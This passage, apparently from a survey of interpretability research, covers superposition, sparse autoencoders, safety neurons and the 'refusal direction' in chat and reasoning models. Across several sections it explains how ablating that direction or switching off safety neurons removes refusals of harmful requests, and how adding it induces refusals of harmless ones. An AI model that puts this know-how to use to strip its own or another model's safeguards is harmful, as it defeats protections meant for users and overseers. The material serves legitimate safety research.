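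*Toy Models of Superposition* tests whether training finds such arrangements. Its small network compresses a list of feature values $x$ into fewer dimensions and tries to recover it:

$$x' = \max(0,\; W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Elhage and colleagues gave the network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon interfere positively, by about 0.31 if they have length one, but a negative constant $b$ can push small positive readings below zero, where the ReLU removes them. Without the ReLU, the network never stored more features than it had dimensions.

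*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same network with equally important features and describes an intermediate state in which directions already overlap but the network still drops some features. All of these results come from synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. If the pattern carries over, features for particular harms are likely to overlap with others, because most text never mentions nerve agents or forged prescriptions.

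Overlap also makes editing harder. Suppose a researcher removes $W_1$ from every activation in the example above. When only the second feature is active, the activation changes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (0, 0.87), and the second feature's reading falls from 1 to 0.75, even though the researcher did not mean to change that feature.

### Reading a feature from text

Feature visualisation is hard to adapt to text because a token can't change gradually, as a pixel can. A program can adjust the list of numbers that represents a token, but the new list generally doesn't match any real token. The program also can't try every possible sequence, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

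Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, offer a partial substitute. A transcoder replaces an MLP with a wider one in which only a few units are active at a time. For each unit, they calculated how strongly every token in the vocabulary would activate it directly. The top tokens for one unit in the first layer of GPT-2 small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, many of them Polish. The calculation ignores how attention and earlier layers process a word in context, so it is better suited to a surname detector than to a feature for the intent behind a request.

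More often, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and read the passages that activate a unit most. Dunefsky and colleagues did this for 50 transcoder units and 50 latents without knowing which was which, and saw a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder units and 38 of the latents.

A clear pattern in the sentences that activate a neuron can be misleading, because the same neuron may show an unrelated pattern in another collection of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in BERT, an early transformer for representing text, and reported it in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets.

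The group then checked whether this was common. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the study's four collections of text.

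Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the result partly by how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest along almost any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ between collections. But in more than one collection, the researchers found some words that became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose, so the neuron axes were not meaningless.

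The "neurons" in this study were entries of the final layer's output, which corresponds to the residual stream. Under the rotation argument, there is no reason to expect an entry there to be more meaningful than a random direction, and the annotators' results are consistent with this. The study is therefore stronger evidence against interpreting units from the top examples in a single source than against MLP neurons being meaningful. A researcher who labels a unit "harm" after reading only attack prompts makes the same mistake, and should also check medical notes, crime novels and news reports.

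### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores features in overlapping directions, recovering those directions would give researchers better units to label than neurons. Sparse autoencoders are designed to do this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used one to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

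An SAE takes an activation $x$ and computes a much longer list of numbers, one per latent. This first half is the encoder:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; e_i\cdot x + b_i)$$

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from these numbers. Each latent has a direction $d_i$, and the rebuilt activation is

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts $e_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $c$ to make the following loss small, averaged over activations from a large body of text:

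$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the activation. The second penalizes active latents, with weight $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower it just by making every $f_i$ tiny and every $d_i$ long.

The example of three directions 120 degrees apart shows why the penalty helps. When only the second feature is active, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). An SAE whose latents point along the positive and negative axes needs two latents to reconstruct it, with values 0.5 and 0.87, so its penalty is 1.37λ. An SAE with a latent along $W_2$ needs only that latent, with value 1, so its penalty is λ. Training therefore favours directions that reconstruct many activations with few latents. If the model's features are sparse, these should be the features' own directions.

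The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate every feature. For a single latent of length one that matches the activation exactly, the value that minimises the loss is $1-\lambda/2$ instead of 1. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses JumpReLU, a newer design that sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. JumpReLU's penalty counts the active latents regardless of their size.

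Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and each SAE explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents did not activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

Training does not label latents, so a person or another language model reads passages that activate a latent, proposes a description, and tests it on further text. To check four latents with simple descriptions, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each. Passages that strongly activated the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge were nearly all about the bridge, while those that activated it more weakly included some about other bridges and monuments. The latent also responded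 to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

Another common score tests whether a description predicts when a latent is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested each description on 100 passages where the latent was active and 100 where it was not. The average score for an SAE with about 32,000 latents was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many descriptions are useful but rough.

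### Safety-relevant latents and public SAEs

*Scaling Monosemanticity* attracted attention for its safety-related latents, including ones for security flaws in code, deception, flattery of the user, and weapons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), an edition posted that year, lists a latent for biological weapons in the 1-million SAE. Its list for the 34-million SAE includes separate latents for the threat of biological weapons, their use by terrorists, the modification of viruses, and the release of dangerous agents.

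Templeton and colleagues warned against reading too much into the existence of these latents, because a model can represent lying without lying. A latent for biological weapons should also activate on a history lesson about them. Without further tests, it counts only as a feature for the topic, not as recognition that a request is harmful. Anthropic reported one causal test with a latent that activates when the model reads a scam email. When researchers activated it strongly, the model wrote a scam email despite its training to refuse. Forcing the model towards the topic was enough to override refusal, so the result doesn't show that the latent is part of the refusal mechanism.

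Since then, several groups have released SAEs for open models, so outsiders can run such tests themselves. He et al. describe Gemma Scope, which covered every layer of the Gemma 2 models in 2024, as the first large public collection. Llama Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and, in 2026, Qwen-Scope followed. He et al.'s own 2026 collection covers post-trained versions of Qwen3. For the two smaller models, it has SAEs for the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at every layer, with up to 65,000 latents each.

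He and colleagues measured how much worse the model predicted text when they replaced its activations with SAE reconstructions. The loss was larger for attention outputs than for the residual stream or the MLPs, and in the residual stream and MLPs it peaked around layers 2 to 4. To find refusal latents, they ran a harmful request and a refusal through the model and ranked latents by how often and how strongly they activated on the words of the refusal. They then used some of these latents to steer the model towards refusing. This method finds candidates quickly, but a latent that is active during "I'm sorry, but I cannot" may track the apology rather than the decision to refuse. The SAEs were also trained on educational web pages, which are quite unlike chats.

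### The missing curve detectors

SAEs can also find features in InceptionV1 that the study of its neurons missed. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers of the network, with two to eight times as many latents as neurons. In mixed3b, some latents closely matched the known curve detectors. Others filled gaps in this family by responding to curves at orientations for which no neuron existed.

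An SAE with eight latents per neuron will produce new directions whatever the network contains, so the number of new directions is not evidence that the network has more features. Gorton's evidence is that the new latents passed an independent test on the same kind of drawn curves that the *Distill* researchers had used to test the neurons. The seven arguments had shown that certain neurons detect curves, but not that those neurons were the only curve features in the layer.

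Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE divided it mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and one latent that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that this mixed latent was a flaw in the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a heavier sparsity penalty. As the penalty increased, the mixed latent's highest activation fell and the ordinary detectors' highest activations rose.

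SAEs trained on the whole of layer mixed3b showed that many features probably spread across its parallel branches, which have filters of different sizes. Gorton had at first assumed that each feature would stay within one branch. Even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their weight in the branch with 5 by 5 filters. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports features that spread across layers as well.

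Gorton presents these as examples, not as a systematic survey, but they support the idea that superposition also occurs in convolutional networks, including in the layer with the best-understood neurons. A language model may contain far more superposition.

### Latents that split, absorb one another or fail to recur

The biological-weapons latents illustrate the problem of splitting. Where a small SAE has one latent, a larger SAE may have several narrower ones, and neither set is obviously the right one. A researcher looking for a single harm latent has to choose a level of detail, though the training settings partly determine it.

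Absorption is harder to notice. Paulo and Belrose give the example of one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent should also activate on "lion", but it may not, because the sparsity penalty favors representing both features with one latent. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length one. Activating both latents adds a penalty of 2λ, whereas a single latent that points halfway between them can represent the same activation with value 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. In the same way, a latent for violent crime might fail to activate on poisoning because a narrower latent covers it. A monitor based on the general latent would then miss poisoning requests, and reading the latent's top examples would not reveal the gap.

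Paulo and Belrose found a more basic problem. They trained SAEs on the same model and the same data in the same order, and changed only the random numbers from which training started. Then they paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing that made the directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder directions gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

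In an SAE with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents had a counterpart in a second SAE. In a smaller SAE for Pythia 160M, 42% did. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unshared latents had good labels. One tracked abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a score of 0.865, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words.

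The amount of overlap depends on the SAEs' design and training, so it can differ from 30%. It grew with longer training and shrank with more latents. It was higher for SAEs with the penalty described above than for TopK, a newer type that keeps a fixed number of latents active. Earlier studies of small SAEs had found more than 90% overlap, but the larger SAEs that researchers need for rare topics, such as particular weapons, overlap least.

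Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses. A model may therefore represent a harm even if a search finds no latent for it, and another SAE might have found one. If a search does find a latent, researchers should check whether it appears again when they retrain the SAE.

### The case for neurons

The weaknesses of SAEs have revived interest in MLP neurons, which are part of the model itself and account for the whole activation. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that earlier comparisons put neurons at an unfair disadvantage because they used the MLP's output, where the axes are arbitrary, instead of its larger set of hidden activations.

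They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The parents…", which the model should continue with "are" and not "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the model's preference for the right verb, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. If $m$ is the model's margin in favour of the right verb, the faithfulness of the kept set $C$ is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\text{none kept})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none kept})}$$

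For example, if the margin is 5 in the full model, 1 with nothing kept and 4.6 with only the circuit, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 90%. Using neurons inside the MLP instead of its outputs made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better ranking method, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and as compact as a circuit of SAE latents.

Arora and colleagues also examined 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most of them, scaling a single neuron up or down could switch the model's answer from the capital to the state. Another language model had labelled this neuron, based on its activations, as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals.

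These are tasks with one right word, and the group concedes that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Harm recognition is vaguer, and refusals are whole replies. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons behind that kind of behaviour. They compared a model before and after preference tuning for safety, ran both on the same text, and gave each MLP neuron a score for how much its activation had changed:

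$$s_i = \sqrt{\text{average of }\big(a_i^{\text{before}} - a_i^{\text{after}}\big)^2}$$

To test whether the highest-scoring neurons affected safety, researchers copied the activations of the top 20,000 (2.9% to 5.7% of all neurons, depending on the model) from the tuned model into the untuned one at every step while it wrote a reply. A separate model scored the replies, with lower scores for safer ones. The last column is calculated from the other three.

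| Model and test set | Before tuning | With copied neurons | After tuning | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, BeaverTails | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Llama 2 7B, HarmBench | 5.0 | −8.0 | −11.0 | 81% |
| Mistral 7B, BeaverTails | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Mistral 7B, HarmBench | 3.7 | −4.3 | −6.1 | 82% |
| Gemma 7B, BeaverTails | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |
| Gemma 7B, HarmBench | 1.0 | −8.1 | −11.9 | 71% |

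Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Chen and colleagues say the safety neurons restore over 90% of the tuned model's safety. Measured as a share of the gap, the effect is smaller in four of the six rows (71% to 82%) but still large.

The safety neurons were also stable. When Chen and colleagues repeated the tuning with five different random seeds, the sets overlapped by more than 95%. This looks far better than the SAEs, but the comparison is not quite fair because every run began from the same base model and the tuning only rescaled existing neurons, so each neuron kept its identity. Chen and colleagues don't know whether the result holds for ordinary tuning, which changes all the weights.

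It is also doubtful whether these neurons are features. The group found that the top neurons promote food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. About 15,000 of the neurons were also among those that changed most when the group tuned the model to be helpful. Copying the helpful model's activations into these shared neurons made the safe model more helpful and less safe. The experiment shows which neurons tuning changes, but nobody can yet say what each one represents, and editing them would probably affect other behavior besides safety.

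Other researchers use the term differently. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) looks for neurons that are active on unsafe requests but not on ordinary text. Switching them off in Qwen3-8B raised the average success rate of attacks by 25.85% across languages, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) selects neurons by how strongly they push the residual stream along the refusal direction. It argues that neurons can't detect which word in a request is harmful, because an MLP works on one token at a time, so they must be transforming a signal already in the stream. This seems right for harm that depends on several words together, which attention has to combine first, but a neuron could still respond to a single alarming word at that word's position.

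### Directions from contrasting examples

The remaining option is to calculate a direction from examples, as TCAV does for stripes, instead of searching through neurons or latents. A researcher averages a model's activations on harmful requests and subtracts the average on harmless ones to get a single direction. This method needs only a modest number of prompts and doesn't require favoured axes or a second network. The same examples always give the same direction.

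Its meaning depends entirely on the examples. Return to the three features at 120 degrees, and suppose that the first tracks harm and the second tracks violent words. Harm is active, with a value of 1, in all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Violent words are active in 30% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones. The difference between the averages is

$$W_1 + 0.2\,W_2 = (0.9,\;0.17)$$

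which is about 11 degrees away from the direction for harm. More prompts of the same kind would not correct the error, since it comes from the prompts themselves. Balancing violent words across the two sets would remove it, but only a researcher who already suspected violent words would think of doing so.

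## The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues subtracted averages in this way for 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, and called the result the refusal direction. In every model, removing this direction from the activations reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later studies found the same effect in other models, but researchers disagree about whether refusal has one direction or many.

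### Calculating and choosing the direction

A chat model receives each request inside a template, which puts a few marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. At these tokens, the model has read the whole request but has not yet written anything. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream there. For layer $l$ and marker token $i$, the difference in means is

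$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H} x_i^{(l)}(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B} x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

where $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ is the set of harmless ones, and $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation on instruction $t$. Unlike a concept activation vector, it doesn't require training a classifier.

Each combination of layer and marker token gives a different candidate. The researchers tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best prevented refusal when removed and caused it when added, provided that it changed little else. Because they chose the direction for its control over refusal, that control is little evidence of what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues accept that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

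### Two causal tests

For the first test, the researchers added the direction to the activations at one layer:

$$x' = x + r$$

When they tried this on 100 new harmless instructions that the models normally answered, the models began to refuse. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The second test is ablation. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, ablation removes the part of every activation that lies along it:

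$$x' = x - (\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r$$

The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. This change sharply reduced refusals, and a separate classifier judged many of the replies unsafe. This shows that safety training in open models is fragile.

The two tests resemble the experiments that switched tree and door neurons off and on in image generators, and here too the side effects matter. Arditi and colleagues compared each model with its ablated version on four general benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives the change in percentage points for the largest model in each family.

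| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Only the TruthfulQA score fell consistently. This did not surprise the researchers, because some of the benchmark's questions are about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which a model might normally decline to go along with.

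Ablation did not always remove refusal. On a separate set of 159 harmful requests, the ablated Llama 2 70B complied with 62.9% without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the start of a conversation), but only 4.4% with its default one. The Qwen models complied at similar rates with and without a system prompt. This suggests that something other than this direction can still produce a refusal in Llama 2.

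### Zero is not the harmless value

Ablation sets the activation along the refusal direction to zero, which may differ from its value on a harmless request. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and its average activation is (4, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The refusal direction is then (4, 1) − (1, 1) = (3, 0), and $\hat r$ is (1, 0).

| | Harmless average | Harmful average |
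|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
| After adding $r$ | (4, 1) | (7, 1) |
| After ablation | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| After ablation and a reset to the harmless value | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Adding the direction moves the harmless average exactly onto the harmful one. Ablation moves the first coordinate of the harmful average from 4 to 0, past the harmless value of 1, so it does not move the harmful average onto the harmless one. If a model stops refusing after ablation, later layers may have lost the information that distinguished the two kinds of request, or the unusual value may have disrupted those layers.

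Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, remove the second possibility by putting back the harmless average $\nu$ along the direction:

$$x' = x - (\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r + (\hat r\cdot \nu)\,\hat r$$

This gives the last row of the table. The tests covered ten models, including RWKV v5, a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Plain ablation made RWKV v5 produce nonsense, while the corrected version left its text coherent. In Llama 3 8B, combining the corrected method with adding a chosen multiple of $r$ controlled refusal more consistently than addition alone. That fits the second row, where addition leaves the two kinds of request at different values.

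The correction matters more for some models than for others. The transformers Arditi and colleagues tested stayed coherent under plain ablation, so disruption of the model was probably not the main reason they stopped refusing. Adding or ablating the direction doesn't show how much ordinary requests vary along it.

### What "a single direction" could mean

The experiments show that each model has at least one direction whose removal greatly reduces refusal. A model could have others that work equally well, and it might use different directions to decline help with fraud and to decline a question it can't answer. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as more of an existence proof than a careful study of how best to find the direction, which leaves both possibilities open.

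In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for other directions with the same effect. They started with a random direction and adjusted it gradually until adding it caused refusal and ablating it prevented refusal without changing the replies to harmless requests. The resulting directions had smaller side effects. Gemma 2 2B scored 55.8 on TruthfulQA without ablation, 47.8 with the difference-in-means direction ablated, and 51.4 with the optimised direction ablated. Across seven models, the average drop in score was 40% smaller with the optimised directions, so part of the damage in the earlier tests came from an imprecise direction.

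They then searched for whole regions of directions that control refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination of some basis directions $b_1,\dots,b_N$ with no negative weights:

$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \text{ not all zero}$$

The basis directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. If they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, which contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (−0.6, 0.8). The weights can't be negative because moving backwards along a refusal direction would weaken refusal.

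Wollschläger and colleagues tested 256 directions sampled from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they studied. Cones with more dimensions were less reliable, as more of their directions had little effect. Reliability fell faster in the smaller Qwen models, possibly because their residual streams have less room for separate directions (1,536 numbers per token in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model).

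Counting refusal directions is of little use, since even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many. The number of dimensions is more informative, but it may still exceed the number of mechanisms. For example, five directions at right angles to each other can all have a cosine similarity of 0.45 with a sixth, the diagonal between them. If refusal depended only on the diagonal, adding any of the five would still push the model partly towards refusal.

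### Perpendicular directions can affect each other

Ablating one of two perpendicular directions leaves the activation's value along the other unchanged at that layer, but can change it at later layers. Suppose the activation is (2, 3) and the next layer adds the first coordinate to the second, giving (2, 5). If a researcher ablates the first direction beforehand, the activation becomes (0, 3), and the second coordinate after the next layer is 3 instead of 5.

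Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interference. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means and ablated each in turn. In the later layers, the activations were then less similar to the other direction as well. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ under study,

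$$\cos\!\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big)=\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu},\lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\!\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big)=\cos\!\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda},\mu\big)$$

where "without" means that the researchers have ablated the other direction throughout the model. In other words, removing one must not change how strongly the other appears.

The researchers added a penalty for violations to their search and found several refusal directions that barely affected each other or the difference in means. Each new direction worked less well than the last, though still much better than a random one. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating these directions together reduced refusal more than ablating any one of them, and ablating four or more reduced it more than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain. The researchers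 could also reduce the first independent direction by changing only the text of a request, so inputs can produce changes along it without any direct edits to the activations.

This is good evidence that more than one direction can control refusal, but weaker evidence that the directions work through separate mechanisms. Two directions can have no effect on each other and still feed the same later component, in which case removing both would reduce refusal more than removing one. The researchers also optimised all the directions towards the same sample replies, which they acknowledge may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

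### Eleven kinds of refusal

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate difference in means for each of eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some kinds were about safety, such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Others had nothing to do with harm and covered requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer, needed abilities the model lacks, or treated the model as a person. The last kind was the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous.

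In Gemma, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling error can't explain these differences, because two directions for the same kind, calculated from different prompts, had an average similarity of about 0.97 or more. The safety directions were more similar to each other than to the rest.

A cosine similarity of 0.5 is weaker evidence of a common refusal signal than it looks, because ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless prompts. If the averages for hate speech, incomplete requests and harmless prompts were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle. The two directions that start from the harmless average would then be 60 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. Any two unrelated groups of prompts could produce the same result.

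Joad and colleagues tested steering on 200 prompts, half of them harmful, chosen so that each model refused half of the harmful and half of the harmless prompts without steering. When they added any of the eleven directions to Gemma strongly enough, it refused at least 92% of both kinds. The other two models behaved similarly for most directions. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which left Qwen's refusal rates almost unchanged and raised Llama's only to 65% and 70%.

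At that strength, any differences between the directions are hard to see because nearly all responses are already refusals. At a middle strength in another set of tests on Gemma, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction, so the directions are not equally effective. They all involve the same trade-off, since stronger steering with any of them led to more refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

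The directions also changed how Gemma worded its refusals. When Joad and colleagues used the direction for unqualified advice, the refusals almost always cited safety. When they used the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all 25 refusals in a sample said that an AI could not do such a thing, even though the requests were harmful.

Ablation gave different results. The table shows how many previously refused prompts, from a pool of all eleven kinds, each model stopped refusing when the researchers ablated one direction.

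| Direction ablated | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Harmless requests that look dangerous | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| A mixture of all eleven kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

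Most of the individual directions transferred poorly, but the mixed one worked broadly. The figures for the general safety direction are puzzling because Joad and colleagues also report that ablating it ended most safety refusals, and safety prompts made up about 65% of the pool.

### One control axis and many representations

These results can fit together in a simple model where refusal depends on a shared component and each kind of refusal also has a component of its own. Activations in this model have the coordinates (shared, kind A, kind B). Harmless requests are at (0, 0, 0), requests of kind A at (1, 1, 0) and requests of kind B at (1, 0, 1). The directions for A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

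Adding either direction raises the shared component by 1, so both cause refusal equally well. The directions differ only in the second or third coordinate, which could affect the wording.

Now take a request of kind B and ablate a direction from it:

| Direction ablated | Result for (1, 0, 1) | Shared component left |
|---|---|---|
| Kind A, (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | Half |
| Kind B, (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | None |
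| Average of A and B, (1, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | None |

Removing the direction for A leaves half of the shared component in place, which may still be enough for a refusal. Averaging across the kinds cancels much of what is specific to each, and removing the averaged direction removes the shared component completely. So a single direction can control refusal even if the model has many representations of harm. This may also explain why Arditi and colleagues' direction worked on so many harmful requests, since they drew their training prompts from four different collections.

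*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence for a shared component. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four prompts, and the four prompts in each set share a topic and format. One asks for something the model can't know, such as the phone number of an invented person, another asks for something unsafe, and the other two are their answerable counterparts. The researchers subtracted each counterpart from its refusal prompt, so the two resulting directions did not share a harmless average.

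In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. At a similarity of 0.75, about 88% of each direction's squared length lies along the axis halfway between them, and the rest is specific to one kind of refusal.

The overlap was asymmetrical. A linear classifier trained to distinguish unsafe requests from their counterparts also recognised unanswerable ones with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on unanswerable requests recognised unsafe ones with only 58% to 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Son and colleagues suggest that the decision to refuse forms first and the reason is determined in later layers. Since a classifier can use information that the model ignores, these accuracies are weaker evidence for this order than an intervention would provide.

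Other results limit how much the shared axis can explain. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) confirms that one direction is enough to suppress refusals from safety training, but finds that even five dimensions do not reliably control refusal in general contexts. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations during over-refusal spread over more dimensions than those during refusals of harmful requests, and suggests that ablating a few directions may miss the cause. The prompts' subject matter could also cause this spread, so it doesn't establish how many dimensions cause over-refusal.

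The shared component doesn't explain everything Wollschläger and colleagues found. A direction that is perpendicular to the difference in means, and independent of it in later layers, can't work by changing the activations' component along the difference in means. Instead, several separate signals may feed into the same refusal decision later in the model. A model could have both a shared component and separate signals, and the similarity of two directions at one layer can't show which mechanism is responsible for a particular refusal.

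### Models that reason before answering

All these experiments assume that the model has largely decided whether to refuse by the time it starts its reply. But reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which can run to many paragraphs, and they could decide at any point in it.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open models. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain, then scored how fully each answer complied, from 0 to 1. Scores varied much less among answers from the same chain than among answers from different chains. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the average standard deviation fell from 0.212 to 0.108 once the chain was fixed, and in GPT-OSS-20B it fell from 0.045 to 0.003. On some prompts, whether the DeepSeek model complied depended almost entirely on the first sentence of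 its reasoning, even when the alternative first sentences meant nearly the same thing.

They also calculated refusal directions from prompts that a model consistently refused and prompts that it consistently answered, instead of from harmful and harmless prompts. They took one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the chain of thought, and the two had low cosine similarity. The table shows the share of 487 test prompts that each model refused before and after ablation.

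| Model | Before | Direction from the prompt ablated | Direction from the reasoning ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

These falls were less complete than they look, because a prompt counted as refused only if its average score was below 0.4, and a prompt that a model refused half the time could score above that. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, the average scores after ablation ranged from 0.29 to 0.89. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that ablation is less reliable in these models than in ordinary chat models.

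It also did more damage, typically lowering scores on reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of their original value. The difference from the earlier models may be partly due to the benchmarks, since an error has more chances to spread in a long chain of thought.

A model reads its chain of thought as it writes its answer, so that text can preserve a decision even after a researcher changes the activations. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote a new one under steering. When they stopped steering but kept the new chain, 48% of the effect remained. Explaining refusal in this model therefore requires including the written reasoning as well as the direction.

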